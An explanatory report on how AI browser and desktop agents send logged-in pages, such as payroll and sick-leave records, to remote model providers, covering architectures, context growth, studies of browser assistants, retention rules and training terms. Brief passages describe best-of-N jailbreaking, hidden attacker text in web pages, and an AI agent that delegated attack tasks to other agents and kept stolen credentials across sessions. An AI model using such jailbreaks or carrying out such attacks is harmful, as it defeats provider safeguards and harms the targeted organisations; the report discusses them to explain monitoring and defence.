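# Data residency and confidentiality when AI agents run on remote model servers

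## The parties and the path the data takes

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly shows a language model the state of a computer system and carries out the action the model chooses, until the task ends. Agents now do office work in the same systems as the staff, such as opening web pages, reading mail and filling in forms. The model is usually too large for an office computer, so it runs on servers operated by a company, the provider, and the agent sends whatever it reads on the screen to those servers. This hardly matters for a public web page, but an authenticated page, which appears only after login, may be a payroll record or a private mailbox. The provider that receives it may keep its servers in another country and have to obey that country's courts.

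*Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two components: the browser, which loads and displays websites, and the model, which decides what to do on them. Software around the browser describes the current page to the model, receives an instruction (click here, type this), executes it, and then either stops or repeats the process. For agents that control a whole desktop, the description can include anything on the screen. Running the model on an input is called inference. The input for each step, called the context, is all the text and images the model receives, including earlier steps that the software sends again.

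### A payroll clerk's task

For example, a payroll clerk at a German manufacturer has to reconcile three records before each pay run, because German employers generally keep paying wages for the first six weeks of an illness. The records are the absences in an HR portal, the messages in a mailbox where employees report sick, and the spreadsheet the company uses to calculate pay. The clerk gives the job to an agent that uses a US company's model.

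The agent opens the portal, which sends the page to the browser over an encrypted connection. The browser decrypts the page to display it. The agent's software takes a screenshot or copies the text, adds the clerk's instruction and sends both to the provider over a second encrypted connection. The provider's server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns an action, such as opening the entries for March. The browser carries out the click, and the next request includes the new page and usually much of the old one. By the time the agent has worked through the mailbox and the spreadsheet, the provider's server may have received names, dates of absence and whatever employees wrote about their illnesses. The employees had no say in this and may not know about it.

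The companies that run the HR portal and host the mail can read their own pages whether or not the clerk uses an agent, but using one changes who else can read those pages.

### Four arrangements

That depends on where the browser and the model run. Each can run locally or remotely, as Ukani and colleagues point out. "Local" here means on a machine that the manufacturer controls, whether the clerk's laptop or a server in the manufacturer's own building. "Remote" means on somebody else's machine in any country, including Germany.

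| Browser | Model | Further parties technically able to read the page | Who holds the login session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Remote | The model's provider | The manufacturer |
| Remote | Remote | The model's provider and the browser's host, often one company | The browser's host |
| Remote | Local | The browser's host | The browser's host |
| Local | Local | None | The manufacturer |

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, offers a browser extension that connects a local browser to a remote model. The extension works with the logins the user already has. Anthropic explains in *Use Claude in Chrome safely* that the extension takes screenshots of the tabs in which Claude is working, that everything visible in them becomes part of the conversation, and that Claude cannot filter out sensitive content. If the clerk asks about one employee and the portal shows forty, the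 screenshots include all forty. The conversation remains available after the task because sessions "live with your account, not the machine", according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome*, so the user can continue them on another device. Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension to process health information, to access work accounts with sensitive company data, or on sites that contain other people's personal information, all of which the payroll task involves. The company's administrators can restrict the extension to approved sites, but if the HR portal is one of them, screenshots of it are still sent to the remote model.

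When both the browser and the model are remote, the clerk's computer does little more than start the job. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser on a separate computer in the cloud that keeps working after the user shuts the laptop. The clerk signs in through a special form, which passes the user name and password directly to the remote browser. The model does not receive them, and ChatGPT does not store them. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI says the user instead takes control of the remote browser to log in, and the screenshots pause while they do.

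Both methods protect the password, but the login session stays in the cloud. After a successful login, a website normally gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each later request in place of the password. Anyone who holds a valid cookie can often open the same pages without knowing the password. OpenAI's cloud browser keeps its own cookies and signed-in sessions for future tasks until they expire or the user deletes them. The host of a remote browser therefore holds both the pages the agent visited and a cookie that can often open other pages in the HR portal.

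Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out remote browsers as a separate product. In *Using browser profiles*, AWS tells customers to log in once and save the browser's cookies and local storage (data that websites keep in the browser) as a profile. A new session that loads the profile starts logged in. Several sessions can use one profile at the same time, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles* (2026). AWS warns that profiles may contain authentication cookies and leaves it to customers to restrict access to the profiles. Browserbase, which specialises in cloud browsers, says the data it saves between sessions can include stored credentials, so it encrypts that data on disk.

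A customer can drive AWS's browser with any automation framework, so the model that gives the instructions could well run on the manufacturer's own hardware. This arrangement, a remote browser with a local model, is easy to misjudge because no model provider receives any data, yet the payroll page is still loaded into the memory of a machine that belongs to AWS. If the customer turns on recording, the browser also saves page content, clicks, form entries and network requests to the customer's storage, according to AWS's *Session Recording and Replay*. Authorised users can watch a session live and take it over.

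When both components are local, no new party receives the page. Microsoft presented *Fara-7B* for this purpose. It has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) and is small enough to run on the user's device, so that "user data remains local". Microsoft designed its successors, the *Fara1.5* models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, for tasks that include navigating sites behind a login. Most products, however, use remote models. Of the eight browser agents that Ukani and colleagues examined in 2025, only one could work with a model on the user's device.

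In *AgBench*, Han, Saikumar and colleagues (2026) marked 527 sensitive items (personal identifiers, credentials, personal records and confidential business information) in the instructions and files for 60 office, research and programming tasks, then looked for those items in the cloud model's recorded inputs. They found 76% of the items there when a cloud model did the planning and none when a local model did. The agents' tools ran on the user's device in every configuration, so the difference came from the model alone. Designs that combined cloud and local models fell in between. With tasks run one at a time on two test machines, 71% and 67% of the items reached the cloud when the cloud model directed a local one, compared with 22% and 13% when the local model led and asked the cloud for help. However, the fully local setup completed fewer tasks. On the machine with the stronger graphics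 card, the local model completed 35 of the 60 tasks and the cloud model 50.

### Residency, sovereignty and confidentiality

Suppose the provider now offers to process the payroll data in Frankfurt. This is a commitment about data residency, the country or region where the data is stored, processed or both. Data sovereignty, which concerns whose laws and orders apply to the data, and confidentiality, which means that only authorised parties can read it, are separate matters, though many buyers assume that a residency commitment settles them too. In *Data sovereignty versus data residency*, an explainer for IBM, Kosinski (2025) calls residency a geographical category and sovereignty a legal concept, and adds that residency often determines sovereignty. However, a provider can be subject to the law of a country where the data has never been.

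Keeping data on servers in one country does not remove its exposure to another country's laws, as a French Senate hearing showed. On 10 June 2025 (French Senate, *Convocation*, 2025), a committee of inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, about data that Microsoft receives through the central purchasing body for French schools, town halls and local administrations. *Not sovereign*, by heise online, reports that he said under oath that he could not guarantee the data would never go to the US government without the French authorities' consent, though he added that this had never happened. His answer is evidence that such a disclosure is legally possible, not that one has occurred. The committee's summary report, *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, condemned the choice of Microsoft to host the national health data platform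 because US laws with effect beyond US borders apply to the company.

Data can also stay confidential when it is stored outside the required region. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considered a European company that stores a backup in a country whose authorities have excessive powers to access data. Its recommendations on transfers abroad accept this arrangement if the company encrypts the data strongly before sending it, and if the keys stay with the company or with someone it trusts in Europe or a jurisdiction with equivalent protection (EDPB, 2021). An authority that seized a payroll archive stored this way would get a file it could not read.

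In the reverse case, the clerk's browser runs in Frankfurt, one of the 14 regions where AWS offers it, and sessions are recorded to a storage folder in the same region. An IT contractor with overly broad permissions to that folder can replay the session and read who was ill and when, so confidentiality fails even though the recording never leaves Germany.

### Personal data and business secrets

The clerk's screen shows two kinds of sensitive information, each protected by different laws. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, covers personal data, which it defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Information about sick leave is personal data, and deleting the names may not change that. The EDPB warns that details of a person's physical, economic or social identity can identify someone whose name is missing. For example, in a plant where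 everyone knows the rota, colleagues could recognise the only toolmaker on the night shift who was away for all of February.

The same spreadsheet may show labour costs per product line, and the mailbox may hold a supplier's prices or a plan to close a shift. When these facts concern the company and no identifiable person, the GDPR does not protect them, but trade secret law can. In the EU, it does so only if the information is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The manufacturer therefore owes its employees a duty over their personal data, and has to protect its confidential business data in its own interest, partly through its choice of who receives it. A tool that strips names from pages before they leave the building helps somewhat to protect the data on absences, but does not protect the supplier's prices.

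### Why encryption does not hide the page from the model

Providers' security pages commonly promise encryption in transit and at rest. Encryption in transit scrambles data as it travels between two machines, so someone who taps the line can't read it. The receiving machine has the key because it needs to use the data. Encryption at rest scrambles data stored on a disk. This protects the data if someone steals the disk, but the service running on the server can still unlock the data whenever it needs to.

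Encryption in transit and at rest does not protect data while the server computes on it. An ordinary model server splits the text it receives into tokens, which are words and fragments of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and performs a very long series of multiplications and additions on them. If the server received the page as ciphertext it could not decrypt, the tokens would be fragments of gibberish and the answer would be worthless. The names and absences in the payroll task are therefore readable in the server's memory at every step. An administrator with sufficient privileges, or an intruder who has gained them, may be able to access the data there. Closing this gap requires encryption in use or another way of shielding data while a processor works on it.

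This explains why the EDPB judged cloud processing differently from the backup. The board was "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" against access by foreign authorities when a processor in their country needs the data in the clear to do its job and their powers go beyond what is necessary and proportionate. Encryption in transit and at rest, even together, did not suffice if the recipient held the keys. The board reached the same result for companies that give a foreign member of their corporate group access to personnel records for HR services, which comes close to the clerk's situation. Its recommendations predate office agents, but their reasoning applies to an ordinary model server, which, unlike a backup host, has to read everything it works on. The EDPB did not rule out that later technology might do such work without access in the clear. Protected hardware, which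 is meant to keep a server's memory unreadable even to its operator, is one attempt at that.

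## What an agent sends from a logged-in page

An agent works in a loop of observing, planning and acting. On each turn, the software sends the provider a request containing the user's instruction, the actions the model can take (click, type, scroll, switch tabs), a record of earlier steps and a new observation of the page. Most of the page content leaves the company in these requests. The model's reply is usually short, such as an instruction to click row 14.

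Carrying out the action produces more data. The click may open another page, start a download or cause an error message, and the software includes the result in its next request. When the payroll clerk's agent copies the first day of an illness from an email to the spreadsheet, the provider's server receives the date in the email, generates it as text for the software to type, and receives it again when the software reads the updated spreadsheet. How much other information the software sends with the date depends on how it observes the page.

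### Page code, accessibility trees, screenshots and tool results

Page code usually contains the most data. The browser turns the HTML that a site sends into a tree of the page's elements, the document object model (DOM), which the site's scripts can change while the page is open. The DOM contains everything loaded into the page, whether or not it is on the screen. If the HR portal loads the absences of forty employees and displays ten at a time, an agent that reads the DOM to look up one employee can send the absences of all forty. The DOM also includes panels that open only after a click and hidden fields, where sites keep values the user does not need to see, such as an internal personnel number.

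Ukani and colleagues saw an agent use content of this kind. One of their test pages showed the price of a pair of shoes only after the visitor responded to a request to create a passkey, a login key that replaces a password. ChatGPT agent found the price anyway, because it could read the page's source code.

Software has to detect invisible text in order to leave it out. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a check that runs in the browser and looks for text that attackers have hidden in a page. It goes through the text in the DOM and looks up each element's style, including how transparent it is and whether the browser displays it. The same check could keep a hidden personnel number out of a request, but it would not keep out the nine other employees who are visible on the page.

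Browsers derive the accessibility tree from the DOM for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. The tree lists headings, links, buttons and text fields with their labels and current contents. It leaves out most of the code and, normally, hidden fields. It includes text further down the page, so an agent that reads the tree can still send the entries for the thirty employees below the visible part of the list.

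A screenshot shows only the visible part of the page, so it leaves out rows further down until the agent scrolls to them. It does include content that the page code often only links to, such as staff photos, charts and scanned sick notes. An agent that controls the whole desktop also captures other windows and any chat message that pops up while it works.

Some agents can also get data through a tool, a function with defined inputs and outputs. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* described tools that websites provide and ChatGPT discovers automatically on supported pages. A tool that returns one employee's absences for March would send far less than any method of reading the page, while a tool that exports the whole table could send more. The tool's developer, rather than the clerk, decides how much data it returns.

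| Form of observation | Rows loaded but off the screen | Hidden fields | Photos and scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page code | Yes | Yes | Usually only their addresses and captions |
| Accessibility tree | Yes | Usually not | Only text descriptions |
| Screenshot | Only after scrolling | No | Yes, if visible |
| Tool result | Depends on the tool | Depends on the tool | Depends on the tool |

Many products combine these forms. *GapLeak* (2026) describes three agents. Browser Use reads both the DOM and the accessibility tree. Agent-E also reads both, but compresses them into a shorter text. DoBrowser, a commercial Chrome extension, reads the DOM of the user's active tab.

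Other open tabs can add to what the agent sends. ChatGPT can work across tabs in the desktop app's browser, and TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs* describes much the same use of ChatGPT's Chrome extension in August 2026. If the clerk has a private mailbox or a bank account open beside the HR portal, an agent with access to every tab can read those too.

### How the context grows

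The software sends earlier pages again because the model has no memory of them otherwise. Suppose the instructions take up b tokens, each page takes up s tokens, and the software keeps every page. Request number t then contains b + ts tokens, and requests 1 to T together contain

Tb + sT(T+1)/2

tokens. Only b + sT of these are distinct, because the instructions and each page then count once. With 2,000 tokens of instructions, 8,000 tokens per page and 20 steps, the agent sends 1.72 million tokens, of which 162,000 are distinct. The first request has 10,000 tokens and the last has 162,000. The provider receives the first page 20 times and the last page once. A task of 40 steps has twice as many pages but needs almost four times as many tokens, 6.64 million. (The formula ignores the model's replies, which are short by comparison.)

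The distinct tokens matter most for confidentiality, because a provider that has received a sick note once has already had the chance to read it. Repetition still matters somewhat, because a sick note from step 3 is sent again at step 20, when the agent may only be formatting a column. Anyone who obtains that request gets nearly the whole task. If the clerk switches to another company's model halfway through, the new provider also receives the earlier pages.

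Developers can reduce the repetition in several ways, and the same example shows how much each one saves.

| Method | Tokens sent in 20 steps | Distinct tokens from instructions and pages |
|---|---|---|
| Send every earlier page again | 1,720,000 | 162,000 |
| Let the provider store the conversation | 162,000 | 162,000 |
| Keep only the latest three pages | 496,000 | 162,000 |
| Replace each earlier page with a 200-token summary | 238,000 | 162,000 |
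| Shorten each page to 2,000 tokens before sending it | 460,000 | 42,000 |

If the provider stores the conversation (server-side state), the software only has to send what is new. The model still processes the whole context at every step, and the provider has to keep the earlier pages at least until the task ends. Trimming and summarising make later requests smaller, but the software has already sent each page in full before it drops or summarises it. A summary can also preserve the sensitive part. A short sentence such as "the toolmaker has been ill since 3 March" may stay in the context long after the software has dropped the email.

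Of the five methods, only shortening the page before it leaves the company reduces what the provider learns. Compression like Agent-E's can do this if it runs on the user's machine, but a program designed to save tokens may well remove menus and keep sensitive details such as diagnoses. Deliberately removing those details, called redaction, is a separate task.

### What ten browser assistants collected

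In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) decrypted the traffic of ten AI extensions for Chrome, each with between 30,000 and 4 million installations, to measure what leaves the browser. These extensions mainly summarise pages and answer questions about them, so the study covers the observing stage of the loop but not agents that click through a site. The count of ten comes from the paper's first version, from March 2025. The version presented at USENIX Security that August omits Wiseone and covers nine.

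The team chose ten public sites and ten behind a login, including a university health portal, Gmail, the workplace chat service Slack, a bank and the website of the IRS, the US tax authority. They tested every assistant on every site, for a total of 200 experiments. On the private sites, the researchers logged in with their own accounts and, where necessary, clicked through to a page with personal information, such as the record of a single medical visit. They then asked the assistant to summarize the page and asked a follow-up question about it.

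They read the encrypted traffic by routing it through Mitmproxy, a program that sits between the browser and the internet. They had set Chrome to trust Mitmproxy's certificate, so the program could decrypt each request, record it and pass it on. This captured what left the laptop, but not what the assistants' developers did with it afterwards.

Nine of the ten assistants sent their requests to the developer's server, which generated the answer itself or got it from a model company such as OpenAI. The exception, ChatGPT for Google, contacted ChatGPT directly from the browser through the user's account. With the more common design, the extension's developer and the model's provider may both receive the payroll page, and the clerk may have heard of only one of these outside companies.

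On the health portal, assistants collected medical records and sent them to their developers' servers. They could then answer questions about anything from the patient's details to the entire medical history. Vekaria and colleagues call this a clear violation of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, but their recordings show only what the assistants collected, not whether HIPAA applies to the companies that received it. Assistants also collected email addresses, complete email threads, personal messages, and students' grades and exam results from a teaching platform.

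When a researcher entered a social security number in a form on the IRS's refund page, the assistant Merlin collected the number. None of the other nine assistants collected what users typed into forms. An agent for office work cannot avoid collecting form entries, because it has to fill in forms itself and check what it has entered.

The assistants differed in how much of a page they took. Merlin, MaxAI, ChatGPT for Google and Monica could extract content on all 20 sites, though not always completely. TinaMind took only what was visible on the screen and often missed part of that. Harpa took the full page code everywhere. Accounts conflict on which other assistants did so. The March paper's conclusion names the extension Copilot (listed as "Copilot: AI Assistant"). But Vekaria told Claburn of The Register that Sider, Merlin and Harpa took the full code on the health portal and four others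 took plain text.

Perplexity's extension instead sent the page's address to Perplexity's server, which fetched the page itself. Vekaria explains in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, UC Davis' article about the study, that the server was not logged in as the user, so for a private page it received only what a stranger would see. He called Perplexity the most private assistant of the group. Because the server cannot reach private pages, this method protects them but would be useless for the payroll task. The address itself can also reveal information if it contains an employee's name or number.

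The assistants missed some information by accident. On Netflix, Tinder and the bank's site, they gave wrong or incomplete answers about film titles, dating preferences, transaction amounts and card digits. The researchers traced these errors to parts of the page in the shadow DOM, a separate section of page code that the extensions did not read. Users could not rely on this gap as a safeguard, since an extension update could close it and a screenshot would have shown the same information.

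Several assistants also sent data to analytics companies, which track how people use developers' products. Merlin sent the user's exact question to Google Analytics. A question such as "Why was the toolmaker off sick in February?" reveals a good deal even if Google Analytics doesn't receive the page itself. Sider and Merlin sent user identifiers to Google Analytics, and TinaMind sent user and chat identifiers to a Google address where, according to Vekaria and colleagues, Google can link them to its own cookies. Harpa and MaxAI sent the analytics company Mixpanel page addresses, identifiers and events such as the user asking a question. Mixpanel also offers session replay, which reconstructs what a user did on the screen. The university's article describes it as recording everything there, but the traffic reported in the paper consists of addresses, identifiers and events.

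Harpa and Copilot re-sent more data than the formula for a single task accounts for. Both stored the user's whole chat history in the browser and sent all of it with every new question. An answer about a medical record could therefore go out again weeks later with a question about a recipe.

In 40 further experiments, the researchers tested whether assistants build a profile of the user. They posed as a rich man born in 1989 who lives in Southern California and likes equestrian sports, and revealed these traits through searches, visits to web pages or summaries. After the searches, ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Monica and Sider could answer questions about all five traits (location, age, gender, wealth and interests) and used them in recommendations, even in a new tab. Perplexity and TinaMind showed no sign of a profile. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses, because Monica and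 Sider got the age and the interest right even when the researchers had revealed nothing.

### Where browser agents run their models

Ukani and colleagues examined eight products that act on web pages as well as read them: Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and Claude for Chrome, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Perplexity's browser Comet, Amazon's Nova Act, Google's Project Mariner, Browserbase's Director and the open-source Browser Use. In December 2025, they reported that all except Browser Use supported only remote models. They counted each dependence on a remote model as a privacy concern, because users have little control over how a provider processes and stores the pages it receives.

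Ukani and colleagues established this from the makers' documentation, each product's setup steps, and source code, without intercepting traffic. Documentation is good evidence of this, since a maker has little to gain from describing a local model as remote, and a remote model cannot choose an action on a page without some description of the page. It is much weaker evidence of how much of each page the seven products sent, or whether analytics companies received any of it. The researchers left tracing page content after it leaves the device to future research.

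Results for one product can be a poor guide to another from the same company, as Perplexity's extension and Comet show. The extension could not reach private pages because Perplexity's server had to fetch them without a login. Comet depends on a remote model, but it is a browser on the user's own computer, where the user can log in. It therefore lacks the limit that protected the health record from the extension.

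The team tested what the agents' browsers remember between tasks. They built a website that stored a time stamp in several places in the browser, sent each agent there, and then sent it back in a new session to see whether the time stamp remained. Comet, ChatGPT agent, Project Mariner and Director saved at least some of this data by default. ChatGPT agent kept cookies but no browsing history. Director did not tell users that it saved data and gave them no way to delete it.

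### What the makers say they capture

The browser assistants' data declarations did not reliably match what the assistants did. Developers of extensions in Google's Chrome Web Store declare what types of data the extensions collect, and Vekaria and colleagues recorded these declarations for all ten assistants. Only Sider, Harpa and Wiseone declared that they collected website content, although Merlin, MaxAI, ChatGPT for Google and Monica could extract it on every site in the test. Perplexity declared that it collected no data, yet its extension sent page addresses to its server. Harpa's store page also included the statement "we do not collect or sell userdata", which conflicted with its declaration that it collected website content.

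Anthropic warns that Claude in Chrome cannot filter sensitive content out of its screenshots. Ukani and colleagues tested this extension in 2025, when it was a research preview, and Anthropic still offers it. In November 2025, Microsoft promised that data would stay local with Fara-7B, but the promise does not cover Microsoft products that use larger models in the cloud.

OpenAI's statements cover several products, one of which, the Atlas browser, no longer exists. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Atlas would close on 9 August, less than a year after its launch. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and to Chrome instead. Atlas kept browser memories separately from chats. In June 2026, OpenAI still warned that deleting all chats did not delete those memories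 or the browser's cookies, so a record of past browsing could remain.

The desktop app has its own browser, in which users can sign in to websites. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* said that ChatGPT asks before it uses a website, unless the user has already allowed that site or chosen a more permissive setting. This permission applies to the whole site, so once the clerk has allowed the HR portal, ChatGPT does not need to ask again before it opens another employee's record there.

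In Chrome, OpenAI's agent Codex can use the logins the user already has. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* stated that the company kept no separate, complete record of what Codex did in Chrome, and stored browser activity only when it became part of the context, for example as page text, screenshots, tool calls or summaries. The model can use only what is in its context, so this exception covers almost everything of interest on a payroll page. The document also advised users to avoid sending secrets or highly sensitive data through browser tasks unless the task required it and they were present to review each prompt. A clerk who wants the agent to work through the mailbox unattended cannot follow this advice.

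Codex can also carry information from one task to another. OpenAI said in June 2026 that Codex can use relevant saved memories while it works in Chrome if the user has turned memories on. In the formula, this month's b (the instructions sent with every step) can then include something the agent learned from a page last month.

OpenAI says it uses screenshots from ChatGPT agent's remote browser to provide the service and maintain safety. The September 2026 text of OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* adds that OpenAI trains models on individual subscribers' data only if they have opted in. By default, it does not train on business customers' data, including what the agent accesses during a session. These terms restrict what OpenAI may do with a payroll page after receiving it, but the agent sends the page whether or not OpenAI may train on it.

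Google's account is less specific. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), published on 4 August 2026, describes auto browse, a Chrome feature that carries out tasks for the user. Berschadski, who directs product management for the business version of Chrome, writes that Chrome "understands" the tabs an employee has shared, the open documents and the online applications in use. The article does not say whether Chrome sends page code, text or screenshots to a model, or where that model runs. It does say that Chrome's history marks the pages the agent opened in the background, which gives the user a record of them.

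Google also describes several limits on the agent. Chrome confines it to sites relevant to the task, which should keep it away from the clerk's bank account. A separate model checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives only data about the action, not the page, but it does not replace the model that plans the action. Berschadski also promises that an agent cannot access data the employee is not authorised to access. The payroll clerk is authorised to see all forty employees' absences, so this rule lets the agent see them too.

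## What the provider keeps and who may read it

After the provider's server answers a request, copies of the payroll page can remain in several places, some for minutes and others until somebody deletes them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish storage periods for most of these copies in their developer documentation.

### The copies one request can leave

The server must hold the page in working memory while the model reads it and writes a reply. For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses again when processing later tokens. Because an agent's requests repeat much of the same text, the provider can avoid recomputing these numbers by storing them in a prompt cache.

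The cache is a copy of the page in another form, although it contains no text. In the first layer of a typical model, the key for a token depends only on the token and its position, so anyone with an unencrypted cache and the model's parameters could calculate the key for every token in its vocabulary and see which ones match. OpenAI stores the keys and values in encrypted form for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic holds them in memory and deletes them promptly when the cache expires.

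Providers also log requests to look for misuse. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs can contain prompts, responses and the results of classifiers, which are programs that label content as harmful or harmless. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* promises to delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for law and misuse. This is hard to reconcile with its developer documentation, which says that Anthropic keeps no conversation content by default except for certain models. A customer without a special agreement should plan for its data to be kept for 30 days.

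Logs expire on their own, but much of what an agent stores does not. The table gives the periods as of November 2026.

| Copy | OpenAI API | Anthropic API |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt cache | Up to 24 hours | Until the cache expires |
| Logged prompts and responses | Up to 30 days by default | Up to 30 days by default |
| Conversation stored for the next request | At least 30 days by default, or until deleted, depending on the interface | Up to 1 hour after last use |
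| Uploaded files | Until deleted or until a set expiry date | Until deleted or until a set expiry date |
| Session of an agent that the provider hosts | Until deleted | Until deleted |

OpenAI stores responses from the Responses API, an interface that many agents use, for at least 30 days unless the developer switches storage off. The third row of OpenAI's overview is easy to misread because it lists the storage period as "None", while the 30-day period appears in notes further down.

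Retention periods are longer for companies that use Anthropic's finished applications. Anthropic's Compliance API gives these companies access to records of their employees' use, including transcripts of sessions that ran on employees' own machines. Anthropic keeps these transcripts for six years unless the company has set a shorter period. Transcripts of cloud sessions have no default retention period.

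Either the customer or the provider may store an agent's memory. Anthropic's memory tool for developers leaves the notes in the customer's storage, whereas memories saved in a chat product usually stay with the provider. Similarly, OpenAI keeps the cookies from its remote browser, while AWS's customers decide how long to keep recordings from theirs. If the agent uses an outside tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other services, the tool's operator applies its own storage rules to whatever it receives.

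People can create further copies by asking for help. OpenAI classes support requests as system data, which it defines as containing no customer content, and Anthropic does not expect health information in support tickets. A clerk who complains about the agent and attaches a screenshot of the HR portal puts sick leave records where neither company expects them. Rating an answer can also create a copy. In 2025, Anthropic stored the whole conversation related to a rated answer for up to five years.

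### Zero data retention

A company can ask for zero data retention to avoid most of these copies. Under this setting, Anthropic does not store prompts or responses after returning the answer. OpenAI leaves customer content out of its abuse-monitoring logs and switches off storage in the Responses API, even if a request enables it. Both companies still allow prompt caching.

OpenAI has to approve customers for zero data retention and can impose further requirements. Anthropic reviews each organisation separately, so a corporate group with several accounts has to request it for each one. Consumer plans do not qualify at either company. Anthropic also excludes its Team and Enterprise applications, except for its programming agent Claude Code, which has a separate arrangement for qualified accounts. The manufacturer's developers may therefore have zero data retention while the payroll clerk,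 who uses Claude through the company's Enterprise account, does not.

The main technical limit on zero data retention concerns features that store information between requests, which agents often need. Zero data retention can apply if the manufacturer runs the agent's software itself and sends each page through Anthropic's basic Messages API. This holds even when the agent uses Anthropic's tools for operating a browser or a desktop, because the software carries out the clicks on the customer's side. If the manufacturer instead has Anthropic host the agent as a Claude Managed Agent, zero data retention does not apply and the transcript remains until the customer deletes it, even if the agent's tools run in the customer's own isolated environment. OpenAI likewise excludes its interfaces for hosted agents, stored conversations and files from zero data retention.

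Developers at a company with zero data retention can use an excluded feature without noticing, because Anthropic's API accepts the request and applies that feature's own storage period. The API does reject requests that such a customer sends directly from a browser, so a web application has to send them through the company's own server, where copies can also collect.

Providers still keep some content even if every feature qualifies. Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag a session. OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material, including the screenshots an agent sends, and keeps suspected images for manual review. Classifiers make mistakes, so a reviewer could see an innocent family photo from an employee's mailbox. Both companies also keep data when the law requires it, such as under a court order. OpenAI also keeps administrative logs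 of events such as new users and changed settings, but these contain no prompts or responses.

OpenAI also reserves the right to make models ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers, after written notice. It may then handle those customers' content in one of two ways. It may store the content in encrypted logs that its staff may not review unless the law requires it. Or, only to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it.

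Anthropic's exception is broader because it covers all customers of its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of these models, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, designated in June 2026, to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, designated that November. By default, prompts and outputs are stored for at least 30 days on every platform that offers these models. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the stored data stays with the cloud company. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out in June that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. A customer can accept storage in one workspace and keep the old setting in the others, and Anthropic applies the change only to later requests.

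### The dispute over retention

Anthropic says it keeps data for 30 days because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. A classifier that checks each request separately cannot detect the series. Stolen customer logins cause a similar problem, since a single request from a thief may look like ordinary work.

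There is some evidence of attacks like this. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The case makes it plausible that a provider needs a record over time, but it does not show that the record must cover 30 days or that the provider must hold it.

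Anthropic's risk report predicted that storage would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", as quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the customers' objections. When a provider begins to store sensitive data, a bank has to tell its own customers about the new data vendor, amend contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Other rules restrict who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and even a careful reviewer at Anthropic is not someone the customer has trained and cleared to read them.

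In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* presented an alternative called Private Safety Processing. The content stays in storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys the customer controls. Automated systems search related requests for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI accepts Anthropic's premise that some risks require monitoring over a longer period, but disputes that OpenAI's staff need access to the content.

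Anthropic announced a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, less than three months after its 30-day rule took effect, and opened it as a public beta in November. The customer can keep the stored requests in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's systems search them and send the customer's security team alerts that contain no prompts or responses. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's staff can review the conversations. Anthropic also temporarily offers some customers zero data retention on the Fable models, and can withdraw it.

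Both companies moved to customer-held storage so quickly that the case for storage at the provider looks weaker. But the new designs still require someone to keep a record, which nobody had to do before. The Stack noted in September that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. The manufacturer would hold a rolling archive of its own payroll pages and would have to protect it from its own staff and contractors. The provider's software also has to read the content to search it, so keeping the provider's staff out depends on the quality of its access controls.

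### Training and human review

A provider that stores a page may also want to train models on it. This adds a risk, because a model sometimes reproduces passages from its training data in answers to other people. The terms vary more by account type than by provider.

| Company | Training on personal accounts | Training on business and developer accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent: only if the user has opted in (September 2026) | Only if the customer has opted in (November 2026) |
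| Anthropic | If the user allows it (late 2025) | Only with express permission (November 2026) |
| Google | Gemini app: yes, unless the user turns off activity history (2025) | Paid services: not without permission. Free API: yes, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK (2025) |
| Microsoft | Copilot: in many countries, unless the user opts out (2025) | Not without permission (2025) |

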